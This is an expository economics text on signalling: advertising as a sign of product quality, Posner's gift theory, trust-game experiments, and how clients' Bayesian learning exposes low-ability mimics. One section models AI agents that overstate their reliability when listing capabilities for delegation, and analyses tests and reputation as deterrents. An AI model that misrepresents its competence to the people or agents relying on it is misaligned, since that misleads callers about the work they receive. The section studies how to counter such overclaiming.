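How often poor products have such an advantage is an empirical question. Bagwell cites a 1983 study by Phillips, Chang and Buzzell, who found that businesses with higher relative quality often had larger market shares and lower relative unit costs. Economies of scale could explain this, and where they are large, Schmalensee's objection is much weaker.

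### Price and advertising together

In the examples so far the price is fixed, but a firm launching a product usually chooses it. Milgrom and Roberts saw that this raises two problems for Nelson's argument. A firm that wants more first-time customers could cut its price instead of advertising. And if good and poor products sell at different prices, buyers can infer quality from the price alone.

Their model lets a monopolist choose an introductory price and an advertising budget. Quality is the probability that a buyer finds the product satisfactory, and one purchase tells her whether she does. The firm cannot change its quality. For any price P, the good firm must spend enough on advertising to remove whatever a poor firm would gain by charging P and passing for good. If the good firm advertises at all, its best price is therefore the one that maximises the gap between its own profit and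 the profit a poor firm would make by imitating it at that price.

A higher introductory price affects this gap in two ways. It reduces first-period sales, which hurts the good firm less if its product costs more to make, because it loses a smaller margin on each sale. It also reduces the number of customers who might return, which tends to hurt the good firm more, because more of them would have been satisfied. When the two effects balance, changing the price no longer widens the gap. If a poor firm would still gain by copying, the good firm also spends enough on advertising to make copying unprofitable.

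A numerical example shows the possible outcomes. Suppose that 10,000 potential buyers value a satisfactory unit at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10. The good product satisfies all of its buyers and the poor product satisfies half. There are five periods, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and anyone who does not buy in the first period never buys. Each unit of the poor product costs 1 to make. If buyers know that a firm's product is poor, the firm charges 2.81 in the first period and does not advertise.

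| Unit cost of the good product | Its price if buyers knew its quality | Its introductory price as a signal | Its advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.75 | 6.16 | 11,200 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.82 | 7,900 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 7.70 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |

When the good product is cheaper to make, a low introductory price is the better signal. The good firm earns more per sale at that price than a poor firm imitating it, because its unit cost is lower, and it also gains more from repeat business. When the good product costs somewhat more to make, the firm combines a raised price with advertising. When it costs much more, a high price is enough. At a unit cost of 6, the good firm can charge the price it would choose if buyers already knew its quality, because a poor firm would rather charge less and sell to more people.

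Banning dissipative advertising can leave both the good firm and its buyers worse off. At a unit cost of 2, a ban would lead the good firm to raise its introductory price from 6.82 to 7.70, and its total profit would fall from about 54,900 to 53,700. Buyers would pay more and learn only what they learned before. Still, the good firm gains little from signalling in this example, because even if buyers initially took its product for a poor one, it could start with a low price, win repeat customers and earn about 53,600.

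Nelson's reasoning also changes when firms choose their prices. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, summarize Milgrom and Roberts's model in the usual way, saying that good producers get more repeat sales, so the first sales that advertising brings are worth more to them in the long run. But Milgrom and Roberts found that an additional sale need not be worth more to the good firm. At the price where the good firm starts to advertise, both types gain equally from attracting a few more customers with a slightly lower price. Repeat business matters because it limits how far price alone can separate the two types. Without it, a good firm with higher unit costs would always lose less from a price rise than a poor firm would, so it would not need to advertise.

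The result depends on buyers seeing how much the firm spends. Mark Hertzendorf showed in 1993 that if buyers see advertising imperfectly and the price already reveals quality, the firm will not advertise to signal, because it could cut its budget without buyers noticing or changing their minds. In Milgrom and Roberts's detailed example, some pooling equilibria also survive the intuitive criterion whenever separation involves advertising. They find separation more plausible because buyers need to know less. Under separation, buyers need to know only which combinations of price and advertising a poor firm would be unwilling to copy. Under pooling, they must also know how common good products are.

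Repeat business can also discourage a firm from lowering its quality. In Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's 1981 model, the firm chooses its quality afresh each period, and buyers leave for good if it cheats them. Suppose a good unit costs 2 to make and a poor one costs 1. Cheating saves 1 per unit today but forfeits a margin of P − 2 in every later period, which is worth 9(P − 2) when the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the relationship has no end. The firm therefore keeps its quality up only if the price is at least about 2.11. That margin would normally attract competitors, but heavy advertising at entry can use up the expected profits. The advertising thus helps prices stay high enough to reward honesty despite free entry, whereas in Nelson's argument it reveals a quality the firm already has.

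### Separation without repeat purchases

Repeat business is one way to make the same expense worth more to a good firm, but a difference in margins can do this within a single period. If a good product earned a margin of 20 and a poor one 10, any expense between 10 and 20 would separate them. This is how Kihlstrom and Riordan's static model works, with firms taking prices as given and advertising serving as an entry fee to the market for good products. Bagwell explains that a good firm will pay a fee that a poor one will not if the good firm's unit cost is sufficiently lower.

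When a monopolist sets its own price and there are only two types, the good firm can usually separate itself from the poor one at lower cost by changing its price than by advertising. Suppose that a good product costs 2 to make and faces demand of 13 − p at price p, while a poor one costs 1 and faces demand of 10 − p if buyers recognise it. The poor firm can earn 20.25 honestly. If the good firm charges 10.97, a poor firm that mimics it would earn no more than 20.25, and the good firm earns 18.2. If the good firm instead charged 7.50, its best price when buyers know its quality, it would have to spend 15.5 on advertising to deter a mimic and would keep only 14.75. The high price works because the good firm has a higher unit cost and so saves more when it sells fewer units. Bagwell shows that a good firm in this two-type setting never uses dissipative advertising.

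Linnemer (2008, *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases*) reverses this result by making production costs uncertain as well. If some poor products cost as much as 3 to make, a price of 10.97 no longer proves that a product is good. A poor firm with that cost could earn 16.2 by charging that price, more than the 12.25 it would earn honestly. A low price would instead attract poor firms with low costs. The good firm therefore needs advertising to deter both types of poor firm from imitating it.

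In Linnemer's equilibrium, the good firm sells as many units as a poor firm with the same unit cost, but charges more and spends the extra revenue on advertising. In the example, a poor firm with a unit cost of 2 sells 4 units at 6 and earns 16. The good firm sells 4 units at 9, earns 28 before advertising and spends 12 on it, which also leaves 16. A poor firm with a unit cost of 1 would earn 20 by copying the good firm's price and advertising, and 20.25 without copying. With a unit cost of 3, it would earn 12 by copying and 12.25 without. The variation in costs makes advertising necessary, but the good firm gains nothing from its quality. It is in the same position as the firms in the one-period example that were indifferent about spending exactly 10.

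Other static models use different substitutes for repeat business. In Linnemer's 2002 model, some buyers already know the product's quality. A good firm's sales to these buyers respond to price much as repeat sales do in Milgrom and Roberts's model, so the firm may combine a high price with advertising.

Hertzendorf and Overgaard (1999), in *Price Competition and Advertising Signals*, introduce a rival. Two firms have the same unit cost, and both know which of them sells the better product. Buyers know only that one of them does. If the products differ greatly in quality, the better firm signals with price alone. A higher price makes copying less attractive to its rival, because a mimic would sell less at that price and an honest rival gains customers when the better firm charges more. If the products are close substitutes, raising the price would lose the better firm too many customers,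 so it advertises. Its advertising is greatest when the difference in quality is intermediate and falls towards zero as the products become alike, because proving a tiny advantage is worth little.

All these models treat advertising as visible spending with no direct effect on demand. If advertising also attracts customers directly, the prediction can reverse. *Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005) considers a good product that costs more to make, so its maker loses less when sales fall than a low-quality firm would. The maker signals quality with a high price and a small advertising budget. Under fairly mild conditions, it advertises less at launch than a low-quality firm, even if it would advertise more once buyers knew its quality.

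### Evidence from markets

The models differ on how advertising should change as a product ages. With repeat purchases and dissipative advertising, a good firm spends heavily at launch and stops once buyers know the product. If advertising raises demand directly, Bagwell and Overgaard predict that a good firm starts with a small budget and increases it later. In both approaches, the price can start high and fall over time.

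Older studies generally found only a weak correlation between advertising and quality, and Bagwell notes that it was stronger for established products. This fits the simple payback argument poorly, because buyers of established products need a signal least. Ignatius Horstmann and Glenn MacDonald offered an explanation in 1994. If a single use is a poor guide to quality, a good firm may have no reason to signal at launch. It can signal later, after customers have tried the product, because more of its customers than a poor firm's will have had a good first experience and will pay a high price.

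Linnemer cites three later studies as support for the idea that advertising signals quality. In 1998 Thomas, Shane and Weigelt concluded from data on the American car industry that manufacturers use both price and advertising to signal quality. Horstmann and MacDonald followed compact disc players from 1983 to 1992 and found that prices fell from the start, while advertising rose after launch and later declined. In 2004 Iizuka reported, from more than 600 yearly observations of drugs between 1996 and 1999, that firms were more likely to advertise newer and higher-quality drugs.

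Researchers disagree about how to interpret the compact disc results. Linnemer considers them consistent with his 2002 model, in which the share of informed buyers matters. Bagwell and Overgaard consider them hard to reconcile with dissipative signalling and closer to their own prediction, because advertising increased after launch. The early rise counts against the simplest repeat-purchase model, in which spending is highest at the beginning. The later decline, however, is unexpected under Bagwell and Overgaard's two-phase account.

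The drug results fit the payback argument better, since newer drugs and higher-quality drugs were both advertised more. But Iizuka did not set out to test Nelson's theory, and firms might advertise better drugs more because informing people about them is more profitable. A correlation between spending and quality cannot show that buyers treat the spending itself as evidence. Quality is also hard to measure, because a product can earn a high rating for features that buyers could have inspected before paying. Erdem and colleagues studied buyers, using scanner records of households' ketchup purchases. Their model distinguishes between what buyers infer from how often a product is advertised and what they learn from the content of the advertising, the price and their own use of the product.

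## Signalling that one will stay: trust games with short-term and long-term partners

In the advertising models, a good firm expects more repeat business because its product is better. The hidden type can also be whether the sender intends to continue the relationship. An employer who pays for a recruit's training wants to know whether the recruit plans to stay, and a buyer who pays a stranger in advance wants to know whether the seller hopes for further orders. A recruit who plans to leave soon may be as able as one who plans to stay, but she has less to lose if the relationship ends, so she is more likely to abuse the employer's trust.

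### Posner's theory of gifts and customs

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, built a theory of social norms on this idea in a 1998 article and in the book *Law and Social Norms* (2000). He starts from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two people gain by cooperating over many rounds but either can gain more in a single round by cheating. Cheating ends the cooperation, so people who care enough about later rounds cooperate and the rest cheat. Posner measures patience by the discount rate. Patient people have a low discount rate, which is equivalent to a high discount factor. Everyone wants a patient partner, so everyone wants to appear patient. Anyone can make a promise, so promises don't distinguish patient people from impatient ones, but a patient person will give up more at the outset to start a relationship than an impatient person will.

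*Signaling Discount Rates* (McAdams, 2001), a review of Posner's book, repeats his example of a gift. A relationship promises a future payoff of 10, which a patient person discounts to 9 and an impatient person to 7. Only the patient person will give a gift that costs 8. If the only gifts available cost 5 or 10, both types would give the cheaper one or neither would give anything, and the observer would learn nothing. When both people need reassurance about each other, two equally valuable gifts would cancel out. Each must therefore give a gift that costs more than it is worth to the recipient, such as one bought for 10 that the recipient values at 2. McAdams considers this the most powerful application of the theory because it explains why people exchange ugly ties and fruitcakes instead of cash.

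The example leaves out what an impatient partner gains by cheating. *Norms and Signals* (Mahoney 2002) gives a version that includes this gain. Cooperation pays each player 30 per round, and cheating a cooperative partner pays 70 once, after which both earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless cooperation is worth 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300, so the patient player cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 60, so the impatient player cheats. A signal distinguishes them if it costs between 70 and 300. The range narrows if players have more ways to cheat. Against someone who copies her previous move, an impatient player could alternate between cheating and being cheated, which is worth 80 to her and raises the lower limit to 80.

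Posner extended the theory from gifts to voting, patriotic displays, table manners and racial discrimination. Druzin (2011), restating the theory, adds wearing a tie on a hot day and keeping one's lawn green. On this view, a social norm is the behaviour that results when people try to show that they are patient. In *Símbolos, Señales y Normas Sociales*, a Spanish translation of the 1998 article, Posner (2007) gives two conditions for an action to become such a symbol. Its cost must suit one type better than the other, and it must stand out enough for people to recognise why others do it. In the book, Posner explains the second condition mainly through "norm entrepreneurs", people such as politicians, journalists and sellers who promote an action as a signal.

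### Objections to the theory

A theory in which any visible, costly act can be a signal is hard to refute. McAdams notes that Posner's only explanation for why people do not signal by burning money is that the practice is unfamiliar. Posner also does not explain when a norm entrepreneur will succeed. The entrepreneur's interests may conflict with those of patient people, because the entrepreneur benefits from every additional follower, while patient people want a signal that others will not copy. Posner did propose testing whether patient people follow norms more closely than impatient people. But almost any theory based on self-interest predicts this, because following a norm requires a sacrifice now and the penalties for breaking it come later.

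Patience can also be a poor guide to trustworthiness. Anyone can grab cash from a till, but embezzlement may take months of preparation before it pays, so it suits a patient thief. McAdams concludes that an employer who easily detects open theft but not fraud might prefer someone only moderately patient. People are also inconsistent in how patient they are. Someone may prefer $12 in 33 days to $10 in 30 days, yet take $10 today over $12 in three days. Such a person can look patient by pledging a future donation, but still give in when cheating offers an immediate reward.

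The theory also has trouble explaining who follows norms. People in small, stable communities know a great deal about one another and should have little need to signal, but McAdams points out that norms are strongest there. Elderly people have fewer future relationships to win, yet they vote more than other age groups, though this comparison is only suggestive because older and younger voters differ in many other ways. Mahoney expects signals to matter mainly in medium-sized communities, because families judge their members by past behaviour and strangers in a huge crowd will never meet again. He also thinks the keenest followers of fashion and participants in street protests are less patient than average, though he admits his evidence is casual.

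Mahoney contrasts gifts with credit records. A young borrower who repays small sums on time shows that she values future credit, and a rating agency sells this information to other lenders. If a thoughtful gift revealed patience equally well, the recipient should be able to sell that information to the giver's other business contacts, an idea Mahoney finds embarrassing and unprofitable.

Two other responses gave signalling a smaller role. Rock and Wachter, in *Meeting by Signals, Playing by Norms*, use signals to explain how people choose partners and norms to explain how they cooperate afterwards. Kahan, in *Signaling or Reciprocating?*, proposes reciprocity as a rival explanation. People who reciprocate return good treatment even when doing so is not in their interest, and laboratory experiments found that this was common.

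### A trust game with a hidden horizon

In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) turned Posner's idea into a formal game. The receiver is a truster, who decides whether to trust the sender. The sender is a trustee, who can honour or abuse that trust. With the payoffs from their experiment, an interaction runs as follows.

1. Chance makes the trustee long-term with probability α and short-term otherwise. The truster knows α but not the trustee's type.
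2. The trustee can pay c for a signal, and does not get the money back whatever happens next.
3. The truster sees the signal and decides whether to trust. If she does not, both earn 5 and the interaction ends.
4. If she does, the trustee can honour her trust, which pays each of them 10, or abuse it, which pays the trustee 20 and costs the truster 10. Abuse ends the interaction.
5. If a long-term trustee honours trust, the two play again with probability 2/3. A short-term trustee never gets a second game.

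A short-term trustee who cares only about money abuses trust, because she earns 20 by abusing it and 10 by honouring it. A long-term trustee who always honours trust can expect 1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 3 games, worth 30 in total, so she prefers this to taking 20 and ending the relationship. The continuation probability, here 2/3, is her discount factor δ. Honouring trust earns her more when 10/(1 − δ) exceeds 20, that is, when δ is above 1/2.

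Without signals, the truster gains 30 from a long-term trustee and loses 10 to a short-term one. She should trust if 30α − 10(1 − α) > 5, or α > 0.375. When long-term trustees are rarer than that, a signal can help them if it meets two constraints:

- Short-term trustee: 20 − c < 5, so c > 15.
- Long-term trustee: 30 − c > 5, so c < 25.

Any cost between 15 and 25 therefore separates the types. Both types pay the same cost and only the reward differs, as with the payback condition for advertising. The signal identifies long-term trustees, but it can miss honest short-term ones. A short-term trustee who intended to honour trust would earn 10 instead of 5 by winning it, so a signal that cost more than 5 would leave her worse off.

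Whether signalling benefits the players overall depends on how many trustees are long-term. If a quarter are, nobody trusts without signals, and the truster and trustee earn 10 between them. Their average combined payoff rises to 18.75 if only long-term trustees signal, at a cost of 15, and only those who signal are trusted. If half are long-term, the truster gains on average by trusting everyone, and the combined payoff is 35 without signals but 27.5 with them. Przepiorka and Diekmann therefore predicted that long-term trustees would signal when they were rare, and that neither type would signal when long-term trustees were common. The intuitive criterion does not rule out the outcome in which neither type signals, because a long-term trustee already earns the full 30 there.

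### The Oxford experiment

The largest test took place in Oxford, with 172 students and university employees who kept the role of truster or trustee throughout. Everyone played one part with signals and one without, in an order that varied between sessions. In some sessions, a quarter of interactions involved a long-term trustee, and in others half did. Each part had 12 interactions in the first kind of session and 10 in the second. An interaction with a short-term trustee was a single game, while one with a long-term trustee lasted two, three or four games. Participants knew only that the average was three.

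In the part with signals, trustees could send one of 11 cards before the first game. The cards were priced from 0 to 20 units, and five units were worth £1. The truster saw how much the trustee had spent. Both players started each interaction with 20 units, so a trustee could afford prices in the lower half of the separating range. Partners were anonymous and changed after every interaction.

Trustees learned before each interaction whether they were short-term or long-term, and the same person could be short-term in one interaction and long-term in another. The difference between types therefore reflects their horizons rather than their personalities. But the horizon is itself the hidden type, so giving a short-term trustee a future would make her a long-term one. The design does not hold a sender's ability or quality fixed and compare her signalling with and without a future. A later section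 covers an experiment that makes this comparison.

The laboratory setting also avoided several difficulties that Posner's critics had raised. The experimenters provided the signal, so nobody had to establish a custom. Trusters saw any abuse immediately, so their partners could not cheat secretly, and a known chance of further games replaced personal patience.

| | Long-term rare, no cards | Long-term rare, cards | Long-term common, no cards | Long-term common, cards |
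|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending by short-term trustees | – | 2.05 | – | 2.47 |
| Average spending by long-term trustees | – | 5.78 | – | 3.72 |
| Overall rate of trust | 36% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Trust in short-term trustees | 37% | 29% | 68% | 49% |
| Trust in long-term trustees | 33% | 44% | 65% | 52% |
| Short-term trustees honouring trust | 41% | 33% | 39% | 34% |
| Long-term trustees honouring trust | 93% | 89% | 82% | 88% |
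| Truster's estimated payoff | 4.95 | 5.48 | 8.38 | 8.14 |
| Trustee's estimated payoff | 11.23 | 8.03 | 18.23 | 12.08 |

Several predictions held. Long-term trustees spent more on cards and were much more likely to honour trust. Trusters responded to the spending, and they trusted more when long-term trustees were common. When long-term trustees were rare, cards also helped trusters choose, and long-term trustees received 34% of the trust although they made up 25% of partners.

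Cards did not increase trust when long-term trustees were rare, contrary to Przepiorka and Diekmann's central prediction. Trust fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). When long-term trustees were common, trust fell from 67% to 50% (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected no change. Long-term trustees again spent more than short-term trustees in that treatment, where the researchers had expected both to spend the same, but the gap was smaller.

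Even where long-term trustees spent the most, they averaged only 5.78, far below the 15 needed to deter a selfish short-term trustee. The signals were therefore informative but did not separate the types as the theory describes.

### Why cards did not increase trust

Przepiorka and Diekmann attribute the result mainly to short-term trustees who honoured trust, presumably because they did not care only about money. In theory, nobody should have trusted when long-term trustees were rare and no cards were available, but trusters did so 36% of the time. With perfect separation, they would have trusted only in the 25% of interactions with a long-term trustee, which would have lowered the overall rate.

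Trusting without a signal was also less of a mistake than the theory implies. If short-term trustees honour trust 41% of the time and long-term trustees 93%, trusting breaks even when about 23% of trustees are long-term, rather than 37.5%. Przepiorka and Diekmann calculate that trusting without cards returned 4.87 on average, almost as much as the 5 from declining to trust.

Once cards were available, a trustee who sent a cheap one was less likely to be trusted than if cards did not exist. When long-term trustees were rare, the chance of winning trust, estimated from a statistical model fitted to the results, was about 24% with a free card, 69% with a card costing 15 units and 81% with one costing 20. A trustee had to spend about 4 units to restore the 36% chance she would have had without cards in the game. When long-term trustees were common, she had to spend about 8 units to restore her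 no-card chance.

The same estimates may explain why long-term trustees spent so little. Being trusted was worth 25 units to them, but spending one more unit raised their chance of being trusted by at most 3.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 units. When long-term trustees were rare, cards raised how often trusters trusted them from 33% to 44%, but these trustees' estimated payoff fell from 13.25 to 10.22 because the cards cost more than the extra trust was worth.

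Trusters gained a little from cards when long-term trustees were rare. When long-term trustees were common, the average truster's payoff fell from 8.38 to 8.14 by Przepiorka and Diekmann's own figures, although they describe trusters as slightly better off in both treatments. Each decision to trust brought a higher return, but trusters trusted less often. Trustees lost 3.20 and 6.15 units respectively, so total gains shrank in both treatments. The trustees' figures are approximations, calculated as if every short-term trustee abused trust and every long-term trustee honoured it for three games.

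### Tests in Russia, Switzerland and Germany

Przepiorka and Diekmann also report one experiment in Nizhny Novgorod and two in Zurich. All three had few long-term trustees, and different participants played with and without cards. As before, long-term trustees spent more and were more trustworthy, but cards did not increase trust in any experiment.

Przepiórka's earlier dissertation, *Reputation and Signals of Trustworthiness in Social Interactions* (2009), examined two possible reasons for this failure. One was that the share of long-term trustees had been only slightly below the threshold, so trusters might have overestimated what they stood to gain. A follow-up with fewer long-term trustees and more interactions produced the same pattern, which counts against this explanation.

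The other possibility was that people had too little time to learn. To test this, Przepiórka had participants play many rounds against trustees they were told were simulated. The short-term trustees always abused trust and the long-term ones always honoured it, but their signals did not perfectly reveal their type. Participants gradually learned to respond well, and the results were consistent with signals increasing trust when short-term partners are unreliable. But this experiment changed two things at once, by giving people more practice and removing the short-term trustees who honoured trust. It also could not show whether human trustees would learn to buy the right signals.

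In *Signaling im Labor*, Wittgrebe (2012) repeated the first of these experiments at Leipzig. The game represented an anonymous market in which a buyer pays first and the seller then decides whether to send the goods. A seller could signal interest in further business by giving up money that did not go to the buyer, as if paying for an advertising poster. The summary published by the Universität Leipzig describes eight sessions with ten students each, six of them with signals. Long-term sellers again sent costlier signals, and buyers placed more trust in sellers who spent more. Wittgrebe could not show that signals increased trust overall, but only 20 students played without signals, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Three sessions used payoffs one third as large, hoping that smaller numbers would help players reason, but this made no difference.

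Such a signal can also work when the trustee's type is something other than a time horizon. In a 2007 experiment by Bolle and Kaehler, honest trustees earned more by honouring trust and dishonest ones earned more by abusing it, and either type could first send the truster a costly gift. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe the results as relatively close to the theory, though not a perfect match.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Przepiórka's dissertation includes a field experiment on whether online sellers with no feedback record can win buyers' trust through costly investments. The results were in the predicted direction but statistically weak. There was much stronger evidence that an established record helps. In data on more than 175,000 offers on eBay's German site, sellers with better reputations sold more and at higher prices.

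## Learning from results: how long a low-ability sender can pass as a better one

A good record helps a seller because each result is evidence of her type, and clients keep seeing new results after she has paid for a signal. An expert who buys a diploma to pass as a high type must still do the work, and if she fails more often than a high type would, her clients will eventually notice. Whether the diploma was worth buying depends on how soon they notice.

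### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to a run of results if we express beliefs as odds. A belief μ that an expert is a high type corresponds to odds of μ/(1 − μ), so a client who is 80% confident puts the odds at 4 to 1. Each result multiplies the odds by the probability that a high type would produce it, divided by the probability that a low type would. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

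ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + ln(P(result | high type) / P(result | low type)).

The last term is the amount one result adds to the log odds that the sender is a high type. If high types succeed in 75% of jobs and low types in 50%, a success adds ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and a failure subtracts 0.69. Failures count for more because low types fail twice as often as high types, while high types succeed only one and a half times as often as low types.

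A low type succeeds and fails equally often, so on average each of her jobs lowers the log odds by 0.14. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how quickly results from one source discredit the belief that they come from another. For a low type who succeeds with probability l and imitates a high type who succeeds with probability h, it is

D = l·ln(l/h) + (1 − l)·ln((1 − l)/(1 − h)).

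Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that the average evidence per result approaches this figure as results accumulate. The figure is zero only when the two types perform equally well.

A client who is 80% confident starts with log odds of ln 4 = 1.39, and 50% confidence corresponds to log odds of 0. At 0.14 per job, a low type covers that distance in about ten jobs. If the client leaves once confidence falls below 50%, ten jobs is her exposure time, the number of interactions before a mimic's results drive the client away. In general,

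exposure time ≈ (log odds at the start − log odds at which the client leaves) / D.

| High type's success rate | Low type's success rate | Evidence per job against the low type | Jobs to go from 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.025 | 56 |

Exposure time rises steeply as the types' success rates get closer. When the low type succeeds 65% of the time instead of 50%, the gap shrinks by more than half, and she lasts nearly six times as long. Failures that are very rare among high types expose a mimic quickly, as in the second row. A better initial impression also delays exposure. In the main example, a client who starts out 95% confident that the sender is a high type takes about 20 jobs to drop to 50%.

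The formula doesn't account for luck. If the client leaves as soon as confidence drops below 50%, just over half of low types lose the client within seven jobs, but 15% still have the client after 20. Low types keep the client for about 12 jobs on average, because the last failure usually takes confidence some way below 50%. About 18% of high types also eventually lose the client under this rule, after an unlucky run.

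The formula also requires the receiver to have some initial doubt about the sender's ability. In a fully separating equilibrium the signal removes all doubt, so the odds that the sender is high-ability are infinite and no number of ordinary failures can lower them. The earlier advertising examples did not have this problem because one purchase revealed the product's quality outright.

### What a mimic has to lose

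Suppose one in five experts who claim high ability are low types who sincerely overrate themselves, so clients start out 80% confident that such a claim is true. Another low type, who knows her ability, considers making the same claim. Her exposure time would be ten jobs. Clients pay 10 per job to an expert they still trust and 6 to one who admits to being a low type.

The eventual loss of her reputation will not deter her if clients then treat her as they would any other low type. She goes back to earning 6, which is what she would have earned all along by being honest. She loses the extra income from mimicry but keeps the 40 she gained in the first ten jobs.

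Let w be the fee she earns while passing as a high type, y her honest income per job, x her income per job after exposure and A the upfront cost of the claim. With an exposure time of T jobs and a horizon of N jobs, where N is at least T, her gain from mimicry, ignoring discounting, is

T·(w − y) − (N − T)·(y − x) − A.

Only the last two terms can deter her. One is the honest income she would lose if exposed, and the other is a cost she pays either way. The table shows her gain before she pays A. The last column shows how much a high type would pay to earn 10 instead of 6 on every job, ignoring the risk of an unlucky run.

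| Jobs in the relationship | Mimic's gain if she can still earn 6 after exposure | Mimic's gain if she earns nothing after exposure | High type's gain from recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | −20 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 | −140 | 160 |

An upfront cost can separate the two types only if the horizon is longer than the time it takes to expose the mimic. With ten jobs or fewer, the mimic gains as much as the high type, so any cost that deters her also deters the high type. With 20 jobs, a cost between 40 and 80 deters only the mimic, even if she can still earn her honest income after exposure. This is the payback condition from the advertising models with slower learning, since the low type now profits for ten periods instead of one.

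If a low-ability sender would lose all future work once exposed, as when a profession strikes off a member who faked a qualification, that prospect can deter her even without a costly signal. In this example, deterrence requires a horizon of at least 17 jobs. Discounting raises that number because the gains from mimicry come first and the losses later. The threat works only on people who can earn an income honestly, since a low type whom nobody would hire without the false claim has no honest income to lose.

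### Advertised abilities in a network of AI agents

This distinction matters for a model in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, June 2026). AI agents built on language models increasingly delegate tasks to one another, and their protocols let an agent list its skills but not how reliably it performs them. An unreliable agent can therefore publish the same listing as a reliable one. Mittal notes that it may do so sincerely, because language models judge their own competence poorly.

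In the model, a high-type provider completes a task correctly with probability r_H and a low-type provider with a smaller probability r_L. Callers pay B_H to a provider they believe is high type and B_L to one they believe is low type, so a low type gains g = B_H − B_L each time it passes as a high type. If listings are free and nobody checks them, the types pool, meaning both make the same claim, and no provider has a reason to pay for better reliability.

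A test can restore separation. If passing it costs a high type c_H and a low type c_H + c, the types separate when c_H ≤ g ≤ c_H + c. These are Spence's two constraints, with a test in place of education. When the test costs a high type nothing, the types separate if c is at least g.

Mittal then argues that reputation can supply part of c. A provider caught overclaiming forfeits future recognition. If callers detect an overclaim with probability p in each period, Mittal puts this loss at around δ/(1 − δ)·p·g. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the loss is 1.8g, apparently enough to deter overclaiming without any test.

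But g in this expression is the premium from overclaiming itself. An honest low type earns B_L in every period and never receives the premium. An overclaimer earns g on top of that until detection and then B_L like the honest provider, so her lead over honesty is worth

g / (1 − δ·(1 − p)),

which is 3.6g in the example. It is positive for any patience and any rate of detection. Mittal's term measures roughly what detection takes away from someone who would otherwise overclaim forever, and an honest provider does not have that income to begin with.

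Reputation can deter low types by itself if callers stop using an exposed provider altogether. Comparing the two income streams, honesty then pays better when

g < δ/(1 − δ)·p·B_L.

This is Mittal's expression with honest income in place of the premium. In an illustrative simulation, Mittal sets the reliabilities at 0.92 and 0.55, so g is 0.37. If pay equals perceived reliability, the right-hand side is 1.8 × 0.55 = 0.99, and exclusion is a sufficient threat. Overclaiming collapses in the simulation once c exceeds g, but this does not settle the matter because Mittal chooses c instead of deriving it from providers' histories.

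If exposed providers keep their honest income, detection still makes a test or deposit more useful. Without detection, an upfront cost would have to reach 10g to deter a low type who expects to overclaim forever, and 10g is also the most a high type would pay. With p = 0.2, any cost between 3.6g and 10g deters the low type but not the high type. This supports Mittal's conclusion that testing and reputation work best together. The proposal also lets providers stake money on a claim and lose it after a confirmed error, which would impose the required loss directly.

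How quickly a caller detects a low type depends on how often it checks the answers, because a fluent wrong answer looks like a correct one. If high types succeed on 92% of tasks and low types on 55%, each checked answer from a low type gives an average of 0.49 nats of evidence against it. A caller that starts out 80% confident that the sender is a high type would fall to 50% after about three tasks if it checked every answer, and after about 28 if it checked one in ten.

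### Firms that work to show they are not inept

So far each type's success rate has been fixed. In many markets a capable seller must also choose to make an effort, and she will only if results affect her future income. George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied this choice in a 2001 article, *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* A competent firm can pay a cost c to raise its chance of satisfying customers from l to h, while an inept firm's chance is always l. Customers see the results but not the effort, and pay a price equal to the success rate they expect.

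Another family of reputation models, covered in a later section, has ordinary firms imitate a type that always behaves well. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, a competent firm works to distinguish itself from an inept one. The title of their earlier paper, *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (1998), summarizes the difference. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, points out that the contrast weakens with more than two types, since a middling sender wants both to distinguish itself from lower types and to pass for a higher one.

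Success can undermine the firm's incentive to work. With h = 0.75 and l = 0.5 again, and customers who expect competent firms to work, the next price is 0.048 higher after a success than after a failure when customers are 80% sure that the firm is competent. When they are 99% sure, the difference is only 0.003, because they attribute a failure to bad luck. A firm with a long run of successes could therefore stop working with little effect on its price. Customers can foresee this, so they will not pay extra for the firm's reputation, and the firm loses its reward for building one. Mailath and Samuelson show that if types never change, the competent firm never works in any pure-strategy equilibrium where its behaviour depends only on its current reputation.

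Effort can last if customers always have some reason for doubt. Suppose that each period there is a 5% chance that a new owner takes over unnoticed, and that half of new owners are competent. Customers' confidence then never exceeds about 93%, however many successes they see, and at that level the next result still moves the price by 0.020. If effort is cheap enough, the competent firm now has an equilibrium in which it always works. A sufficient condition is that, at every level of reputation the firm can reach,

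c ≤ δ·λ·(h − l)·(price after a success − price after a failure),

where λ is the probability that the firm keeps its owner. A competent firm can thus benefit from its customers' fear that it may have changed hands. The chance of replacement must not be too high, though. If a new owner arrived every period, past results would reveal nothing about the present one.

This equilibrium is not the only one. If customers expect no effort, they learn nothing from results, and the firm has no reason to work. Mailath and Samuelson also exclude equilibria in which customers jointly punish a bad result with several periods of low prices. Such punishments could motivate even a firm that everyone knows to be competent. They exclude these equilibria because customers who each see only their own experience would find it hard to coordinate.

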